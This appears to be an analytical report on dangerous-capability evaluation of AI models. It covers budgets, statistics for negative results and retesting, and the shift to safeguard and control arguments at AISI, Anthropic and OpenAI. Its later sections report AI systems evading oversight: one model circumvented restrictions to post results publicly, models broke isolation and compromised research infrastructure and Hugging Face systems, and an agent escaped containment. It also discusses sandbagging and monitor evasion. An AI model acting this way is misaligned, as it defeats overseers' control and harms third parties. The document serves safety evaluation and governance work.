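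Even a real plateau can depend on how the evaluator runs the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 stopped improving before 5 million tokens when it got no feedback, but was still improving at 5 million when McFadyen and colleagues told it whether its answers were correct. An evaluator should therefore change the feedback or the scaffold before treating a plateau as the model's limit.

For some tests, there is no known budget at which a negative result becomes informative. Scores did not plateau for the seven models that AISI tested on two simulated networks, and METR notes that the score at the plateau is undefined if scores never level off. The evaluator then has to limit the claim to the budgets tested or forecast the results at larger ones.

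### Making more runs on the hardest tasks

Supporting the second premise, on trials, can take hundreds of runs per task. Evaluators can free up some of these runs by doing fewer where the answer is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source tool that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores.

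Early stopping is risky when successes are rare, because a long series of failures can look conclusive until the first success. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It probably saves few runs on the tasks that matter most for a negative result, but evaluators can use the runs it saves on other tasks to test these more. An evaluator who planned 10,000 runs and saved 57% could use those 5,700 runs to put an upper bound of 1% on the success rate for each of 19 hard tasks, if the model fails every time.

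*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) keeps every task eligible for sampling, while other methods save money by dropping whole tasks. This matters if a dangerous ability might show up on only one task. But the paper's method, optstop, controls the precision of an estimate, not the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, so the final claim still needs a test with a fixed error rate.

### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

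If runs with small compute budgets could predict the results of runs with large ones, evaluators could draw conclusions about budgets they can't test. AISI is developing methods for this but calls it an open question whether they can work. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of predicting how many tasks a model will solve in many independent attempts from only a few.

The average success rate isn't enough for this, because extra attempts don't help on tasks that the model never solves. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how the success rate p varies across tasks. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each task. The forecast for k attempts is the average of

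1 − (1 − p)^k

over that distribution. They also make more runs on the hardest tasks, which largely determine the result when k is large. With 10,000 runs spread over a whole benchmark, their forecasts came much closer than earlier methods to the results of making 10,000 runs on every task.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows how much such a forecast depends on the assumed curve. With n runs per task, the data can determine the share of tasks solved within n attempts. Beyond n, different mixtures of easy and hard tasks usually fit the data equally well but give different forecasts, and adding tasks doesn't resolve this. In public data from mathematics and programming tests, 16 runs per task left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. With 64 runs per task, the uncertainty for both models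 on the MATH benchmark fell to about 3%. An evaluator who wants a forecast should therefore run each task more times before adding new tasks.

Forecasts are least useful when the model has never succeeded. Singh and Singh give a cautious bound that doesn't assume a particular curve. If a share a of the tasks is still unsolved after n attempts, at least a^(k/n) will be unsolved after k. Suppose a model fails all five runs on each of 71 tasks. At 95% confidence, a is at least 95.9% for tasks of this kind, so the model could solve up to 34% of them within 50 attempts and nearly all of them within 1,000.

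Evaluators can learn more from failures by measuring how close the model came to the dangerous output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that a model gives to revealing keywords in its answers about 19 substances. It extrapolates from the highest probabilities in the test to predict how often users' queries will exceed a level that almost none of the test queries reached. With 1,000 test queries, the average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.76, compared with 4.04 for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution. However, the evaluator needs access to the model's output probabilities, and an equivalent measure is hard to find for a long hacking run, which can succeed in many ways.

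Evaluators can also predict a model's score on one test from its results on another. *PACE* (2026) uses simple questions to predict agents' scores on four benchmarks, with an average error below 4 points and at less than 1% of the cost. That is accurate enough to show that a new model needs a full test, but not to rule out a 1% success rate when that is the concern.

None of these methods predicts what a model would do in much longer runs. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts in which the model learns from earlier ones, and such learning is the main advantage of a long run. An evaluator who extrapolates a capability curve should at least check the method on existing data, for example by fitting the curve to results up to 5 million tokens and comparing its prediction with the results at 50 million.

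### What a success would cost

Irregular's measure, cost per success, shows whether an attack is affordable. On difficult hacking tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. It is high at very small budgets because almost no run succeeds, and at very large ones because much of the extra money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem at all. AISI suggests using the point where cost per success is lowest to choose a budget without overspending.

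The token budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker would pay, but it is too small for a test of inability. If the success rate in AISI's example rises logarithmically from 5% to 30% and every run uses its full budget, the cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 2.9 million tokens per run. The success rate there is only 8%, so an evaluator who stopped at that budget would miss most of the model's ability.

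If every run fails, the evaluator can still calculate a minimum for the expected cost per success. That cost is C/p, where C is the cost of one run and p is the success rate. After n failures, p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least about nC/3, a third of what the evaluator spent. For example, 300 failed runs at $10 each cost $3,000 and show that a success would cost at least $1,000 on average. To show that it would cost at least $1 million, the evaluator would have to spend $3 million. A lucky attacker could pay much less than the average, and the average falls with the price of tokens.

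### Giving the evaluator an advantage

An evaluator with a small budget can address the fourth premise, on elicitation, by making the task easier than it would be for an attacker. If the model fails even then, someone without the same help will probably fail too. A success is harder to interpret, though, because the model might have needed the help.

The most basic advantages an evaluator can have are a version of the model without refusal training and access to fine-tuning, and only the developer can provide these for a closed model. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes how developers voluntarily gave British and American government evaluators deep access to their systems in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share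 their models, so it relies on their goodwill.

Feedback is easier to provide. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, varying how the model spent the same token budget.

| Strategy | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Best of several answers | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Repeated revision with feedback | 57.8% | 93.3% |

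At 20,000 tokens, every strategy that used feedback solved at least 97.8% of the tasks, while the two without feedback levelled off well below 100%. An evaluator who used only those two would have mistaken their plateau for the model's limit. The experiment is small, but it shows that feedback can reveal ability that extra tokens alone don't.

Hints can replace compute in a similar way. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an astronomy task in which agents estimate redshift. Their score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With no information about the method, a larger budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because agents went further with a wrong approach. With information about the interface, a larger budget raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, every run matched the reference score, so the budget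 made no difference. So if a model fails a dangerous task even with the full protocol, it probably didn't fail because it lacked time to find the method.

Splitting a task into steps helps with elicitation and also makes a small number of runs more informative. If a model completed each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones 90% of the time, it would finish the whole attack in only 3.4% of runs, and there would be about a 70% chance that ten full runs all failed. If the evaluator instead started ten runs at each step, about nine of the ten would complete that step, which would make the danger obvious.

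Testing one hard step separately can also produce a negative result with much less compute, because each run begins just before that step. If every version of an attack has to pass the step and the model fails it in all 299 attempts, the success rate of the whole attack is below 1% at 95% confidence, however good the model is at the rest. This conclusion holds only if there is no way around the step and the prepared starting point is at least as favourable as any the model would reach by itself.

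### Checking the procedure on a capable model

Advantages help only if the whole procedure works, so the evaluator should also run it on a positive control. The control also helps set the budget. On The Last Ones, for example, even the most capable model would have failed with a cap below 30 million tokens. A weaker model may need more tokens than the control, so the control gives only a minimum budget.

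Kaur calculates that if a procedure succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts on a benchmark for a rare harm. Running a positive control therefore takes little work compared with the extra prompts the evaluator would otherwise run.

### Using AI agents to improve elicitation

An evaluator who has no scaffold specialist can have an AI agent search for a better scaffold, using a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such a search costs about $22,000, which is less than some large evaluations, and the evaluator can reuse the scaffold in later tests.

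When the model never completes the dangerous task, the evaluator, like an attacker, needs partial scores or easier tasks to guide the search. If the model under test also does the searching, the evaluator relies on it not to hold back.

Agents can also elicit ability by training the model further, but *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that their gains slowed as they used more tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agents made about 90% of their improvement in the first half of the token budget, and the second half, about 11 million tokens, added only 2.1 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, they gained 51.8 points in the first half and 9.8 in the second. On harder tasks, extra tokens helped agents refine their initial strategy but did not lead them to a better one. Automated elicitation is therefore good at finding improvements that an ordinary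 engineer would make, but its failure to find any is weaker evidence that no unusual strategy would succeed.

### Testing a system while it learns

Evaluators need a different kind of test for the fifth premise, on identity, if the system learns after release. Testing after every change is impractical when a system changes often and differently for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting copies of the system develop in a sandbox before release, with each copy having its own long history of work.

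The evaluators can write some of these histories in advance and have simulated users respond to the system in others. They can also let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, they pause its learning, test its abilities and let it continue. The results show how often ordinary work leads to a dangerous ability, and how much effort an attacker would need to make the system develop one.

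Developers can also use these histories to train a monitor that forecasts whether a deployed copy is heading towards a threshold. The histories record the system's state at each moment in the sandbox, what it did next and how it scored later. The monitor should also give a warning when its forecasts become unreliable.

Evaluators need 299 histories to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 1% of them. If they pause each history ten times and make 50 test runs at each pause, at $10 per run, the testing costs about $1.5 million, not including the simulated work.

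Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe two obstacles from the theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies start a distance δ apart and the gap grows at a rate λ, it reaches a size Δ after

t = ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

Beyond that time, forecasts accurate to within Δ are impossible. If the gap doubles every session, measuring the starting state ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 sessions. Weather forecasts have the same problem, even though meteorologists understand the governing equations well.

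The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states it settles into from many different starting points. For example, stored memories might influence what a system retrieves, which then influences what it stores next. Every sandbox run could settle into harmless behaviour even though a rare sequence of inputs, which an attacker can look for, would lead to dangerous behaviour.

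Chaos and multiple attractors are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. An evaluator can detect chaos from one pair of diverging histories, or another attractor from one unexpected outcome, but would need to know every possible state to show that neither exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both plausible in AI systems that learn, but say that only experiments can show how common or severe they are. They recommend starting with systems that already have memory, because developers can use the results to design systems that are easier to predict.

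### Limiting change and deciding when to retest

A developer can also limit how much a system changes after it is tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping it from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and adding a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor detects a loss of predictability. They also favour contractive update rules, which make copies with different histories more alike over time. These measures make the system less able to learn from its users, so commercial pressure gives developers a reason not to adopt them.

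The sixth premise, on time, needs a rule for when the result stops counting. An expiry date based on the margin is a start, but several events should bring the next test forward:

- The developer changes the model's weights, tools or memory, or the system rewrites its own scaffold.
- Someone publishes a scaffold that does much better than the evaluator's on comparable tasks.
- A monitor or a cheap predictive test shows an unexpected rise in ability.
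- Tokens become much cheaper.

The last trigger is easy to overlook because the system itself doesn't change. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, an attacker can buy ten times as many for the same money. In AISI's example, that would add about 18 percentage points to the success rate. Triggers only work if someone notices the change, and sensitive ones cause many unnecessary tests.

### Whether repeated testing teaches a system to pass

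Frequent tests may make later results less reliable. A system passes a test for a dangerous ability by failing its tasks, and it could learn to fail them without losing the ability.

Evaluators can keep a model from learning directly from the test by suspending learning while it runs, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, or by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards. But the tasks may still end up in later training data, and a developer may repeatedly adjust a model until it gets the desired result. Keeping tasks private and replacing them regularly helps with both problems, although new tasks cost money and make scores harder to compare over time.

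A harder case is a system that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a system might also explore differently in a sandbox. Kaur points out that more tests may then add little. If a model follows one policy whenever it detects a test, every result depends on that policy, so ten negative results are much weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

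In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the properties of individual questions from the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that these estimates could be used to detect naive sandbagging, meaning crude attempts to underperform on purpose. The benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusal and truthfulness, so the method still needs testing on dangerous capabilities. A model that chose carefully which questions to fail would also be harder to catch.

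### Realism and security

The most informative cyber test gives a model everything a real attacker has, which can make the test dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which models had open internet access and some safety filters were disabled. In 2026, agents in one of these tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

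These changes make the tests safer, but a negative result can then be weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. A model with restricted internet access may be unable to find documentation or download a tool that any attacker could get. If a monitor stops a suspicious run, the evaluator should count the run as unfinished rather than failed, because the model might have succeeded.

A stored copy of the web solves part of the problem. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now use one during training. If an evaluator provided one, the model could still read documentation and published exploits, but it couldn't open accounts, use online services or practise on live systems.

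Evaluators can measure some of the effect of removing live access by giving a model harmless tasks with and without it. They can also test a stronger model as a positive control. If Astra can still build an exploit chain in the closed environment, the restrictions alone don't explain why a weaker model fails.

### A negative claim written out in full

*BudgetBench* recommends stating the task, model, budget and estimated uncertainty for every claim. A claim about a dangerous capability also needs a named opponent and an expiry date. The table gives an invented example, with prices based on AISI's average of $10 per 50 million tokens.

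| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model M with fixed weights and no memory between runs, tested on 1 December 2026 |
| Task | A 20-step attack on a simulated company network, in which every known route passes through step 13 |
| Actor | A criminal group without the weights or fine-tuning access, which can try step 13 at most 50 times before the network's defenders shut it out |
| Budget | 200 million tokens per full attack ($40), or 20 million per try at step 13 ($4) |
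| Scaffold | The best public agent software, with compaction, a stored copy of the web and a version of M without refusal training |
| Runs | 60 full attacks, none of which passed step 13, and 2,995 separate tries at step 13, all of which failed |
| Positive control | A stronger model passed step 13 in 45 of 50 tries |
| Slope at the cap | Average progress rose from 58.0% to 58.2% of the steps in the last doubling, so g_cap is 0.7, with an upper limit of 0.9 |
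| Expiry | 19 February 2027, or earlier if a retest trigger occurs |

The 2,995 failures show with 95% confidence that M passes step 13 in fewer than 0.1% of tries. The group's chance of completing the attack in 50 tries is therefore below 5%. The slope is below the limit of 1 that the evaluator set in advance, so more tokens per attack would probably not have helped. The positive control shows that a capable model could have passed the step under the same conditions.

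The expiry date assumes a fourfold margin in time horizon and a doubling time of 40 days, the fastest recent estimate. Two doublings would use up the margin in 80 days. The doubling time was estimated across successive new models, so the date is probably cautious for M itself. The date matters more for M's successors, which need their own test by then.

The runs cost about $14,600 in total, including the control. The claim still depends on real networks resembling the simulated one and on nobody finding a way around step 13.

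The conclusion also depends heavily on the limit of 50 tries. For an attacker with a private copy of the network, $200,000 would pay for 50,000 tries at step 13. To show that this attacker's chance of success is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 2.9 million failures, which would cost nearly $12 million.

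## What developers and rules rely on when inability cannot be shown

A developer that can't afford millions of failed runs can concede that its model may have the dangerous ability and argue for safety on other grounds. Stelling and colleagues list two common alternatives. The developer can argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to try to cause it (an alignment argument). During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both came to rely less on inability arguments and more on control and alignment.

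When a developer cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it needs evidence about its safeguards. It has to show how often they stop a harmful attempt, how quickly staff notice one that gets through, and whether staff can still limit the damage by then. Capability tests no longer have to come out negative, but they still help the developer decide how strong the safeguards should be.

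A safeguards argument also covers fewer situations than an inability argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case applies only to a given context. Safeguards depend on context more than abilities do. For example, a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on someone who has stolen the weights, but a sound inability argument would still apply.

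### When tests point neither way

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on catastrophic risks, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3 that these commitments were harder to apply than it had expected. Some models clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

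Anthropic gives the example of biology, where its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

Failing an easy test is often much stronger evidence of safety than passing it is of danger. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models would pass a quick biology test, but so would 70% of harmless ones. A failure then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 30, while a pass multiplies them by only 1.4. The test is useful as long as models fail it, but once they pass, the developer loses its evidence of safety and learns little about whether they are dangerous.

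Harder tests take too long. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Even a clear negative result would have applied only to the older models it tested.

Anthropic has responded to this uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway. In May 2025 it activated a standard aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Its measures include classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic could do this alone and at reasonable cost. Precaution is much harder to sustain when the safeguards are expensive, because a false alarm then costs more. For the highest level of security, which would protect model weights against the most capable state attackers, Anthropic cites a RAND report that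 calls it "currently not possible".

### Whether version 3 weakened the policy

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that covers its models' abilities, how they could cause harm, the safeguards in use and the overall risk. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to Anthropic's models in February.

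An obvious criticism is that a goal the company grades itself on is weaker than a condition for launching a model. Stelling and colleagues raised a more general form of this criticism in December 2025, before version 3 appeared. They found that several developers had made their commitments less specific or less strict without a clear justification. They think a policy should commit the developer to pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place. They also warn that outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat from earlier commitments unless the developer keeps a log of changes and the reasons for them.

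Anthropic says it changed the policy's structure because its uncertainty about thresholds made a weak case for joint action by the industry, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

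The first reason is a good argument against thresholds that require proof of ability. It's a weaker argument for softer commitments, since a policy could instead require strict safeguards whenever tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's case against that alternative depends on the other two reasons, which concern cost and competition rather than evidence.

Regular reports help with the premise about time, but six months is a long interval between them. At the fastest recent rate of progress on AISI's hacking tasks, abilities would double about four times in that period. The reports have at least given outsiders an argument to examine, and METR used them for its two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research.

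### OpenAI's move to safeguards

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI then needs a negative result to forgo the safeguards, whereas under a pure inability argument it would apply them only after a positive result.

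Two failures that came to light in the summer of 2026 showed why safeguards were also needed before release. The first involved an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's tests before internal use had missed. In one case, the model was told to share its results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. In another case, the model got around a security control through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

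OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it, then restored limited access. These failures concern what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, but they also suggest that short capability tests can mislead. In a ten-minute test, a model that would search for an hour may look as contained as one that stops after a few minutes.

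The second failure happened in July, when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity capabilities. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test them fully. OpenAI faced the same conflict between realism and safety as AISI did in its cyber tests.

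In August, after a few days of preliminary results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

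Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion, the model would have spent those weeks under weaker controls. This case shows that the delay between suspicion and proof can matter, though one correct precaution doesn't show how many future ones will be unnecessary.

As a precaution, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If a developer spent $10 million on agents' inference, monitoring at that rate would add about $2 million. Unlike the cost of monitoring, the cost of a capability test doesn't grow with the number of people who use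 the model afterwards.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of a safety case to training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

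OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The table follows the summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
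| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

OpenAI doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm during research, so it relies on containment at that stage. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Containment matters less from then on, and the safety review has to include enough evidence about alignment and monitoring to make up for that.

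### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can't judge most of these safeguards by testing a released model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alerts.

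In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

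The fourth organisation, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with records of past training and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish what it requested and what it received.

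OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so readers outside the company will learn least about the models that no outsider can test. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and can act on it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow remits, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects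 to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they fall short of the promise.

The terms also bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. However, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is better than an ordinary redaction because readers at least know that evidence is missing.

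### What the law requires of tests

The European Union's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely largely on documents that developers write themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The Code is the most specific of the three about elicitation. Developers who sign it commit to using state-of-the-art methods, matching what realistic misusers could draw out of the model, and giving their evaluation teams adequate compute, though it doesn't define "adequate" with a number. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when a model's risks have not changed.

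SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and to review it at least once a year. It lets developers choose the tests. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither the Code nor the two state laws set a minimum token budget, number of runs or spending level for a test. The compute figures in these rules refer to training and help determine which models the rules cover.

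A fixed minimum token budget for evaluations would be easy to check, but it would soon be too low because newer models keep gaining from larger budgets. The Code's requirement to match realistic misusers adapts better. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens would have trouble defending that choice when an attacker can buy 50 million for about $10. But the developer is the first to decide which misusers are realistic.

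Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to follow their policies, but also a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most companies' policies, and commitments worded this way are hard to violate.

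OpenAI's governance framework leaves much to judgement. The company combines test results with red-teaming and expert advice to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions could trigger retesting if they are precise enough for someone to notice when they occur.

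By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, legally requiring the access that OpenAI now grants by agreement.

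### How the six premises return

Developers also test safeguards with limited time and money. The premises of the inability argument therefore come back in a different form.

| Premise | What a safeguards argument has to assume |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The testers have tried the kinds of attack and misbehaviour that will occur |
| Trials | They made enough attempts for a rare gap to show |
| Compute | A longer search would not have found a way through |
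| Elicitation | No attacker, including the model itself, is much better at evasion than the testers |
| Identity | The safeguards in use are the ones tested, and nobody has switched them off |
| Time | The safeguards keep up with new attacks and stronger models |

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model bears on most of these assumptions. The company's tests had not covered how the model would behave, and the model found gaps by searching longer than its predecessors had. OpenAI checked the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

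A small set of replayed incidents can't rule out rare failures, however. If a developer replayed 20 incidents and its safeguards caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. OpenAI adds that the model did not necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in each replay, which reduces the number of useful trials.

The assumption that the deployed system is the same as the tested one is also fragile. OpenAI says it made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since kept tuning them to interrupt users less often without weakening protection. This is sensible, but it means the safeguards in use are not quite the ones it tested. Stelling and colleagues point out that safeguards may also need updating when outsiders build better scaffolds, even if the model's own abilities stay the same.

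Developers usually say they don't rely on any single safeguard. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attempts get past all three. But if 2% of attempts use a method that defeats all three, and the other misses are independent, about 2% get through, or 20 times as many. Testing each safeguard separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases, so the developer also has to attack the whole system with all three in place.

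A control argument also depends on an inability argument, because it holds only if neither the attacker nor the model can defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework describes three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. At the second tier, the model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control.

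If a model reached that third tier, monitoring could no longer support the argument, and the developer would have to rely on containment and alignment. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone during research, and containment ends when staff begin using the model for ordinary work. The developer therefore has to show that the model has not reached that tier, which requires a negative capability result. This result only has to show that the model can't evade particular monitors, a narrower claim than the original one that it can't cause harm in general, but a model that hides its abilities can undermine both claims.

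### Repairing safeguards in use

The main advantage of safeguards is that developers can watch them working and repair them. A mistaken inability claim may go unnoticed until the model causes harm, because a developer that believes a model can't do something has little reason to watch for it.

Monitoring can help developers catch a failure even if no capability test predicted it, as an incident in September shows. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its containment on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of protection.

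The response was slower than the detection, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert about it within 30 minutes. The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control helps only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act, and those steps took most of the time in September.

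An absence of reported incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. This is another negative result, and its value depends on how many circumventions the monitor would have detected. Testers can estimate that by having a model attempt forbidden actions and counting how many trigger alerts, which serves the same purpose as a positive control in a capability test. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two organisations have a preliminary agreement for another assessment.

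Repair works best against harms that build up over time. OpenAI's investigators can connect suspicious activity across several accounts and stop a hacking campaign before it succeeds. But once someone has copied a dangerous laboratory protocol, the investigators can't take it back, so safeguards against such harms have to work the first time.

A developer can no longer monitor or repair a model after publishing its weights. The developer then has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that its safety training would survive others' attempts to remove it.
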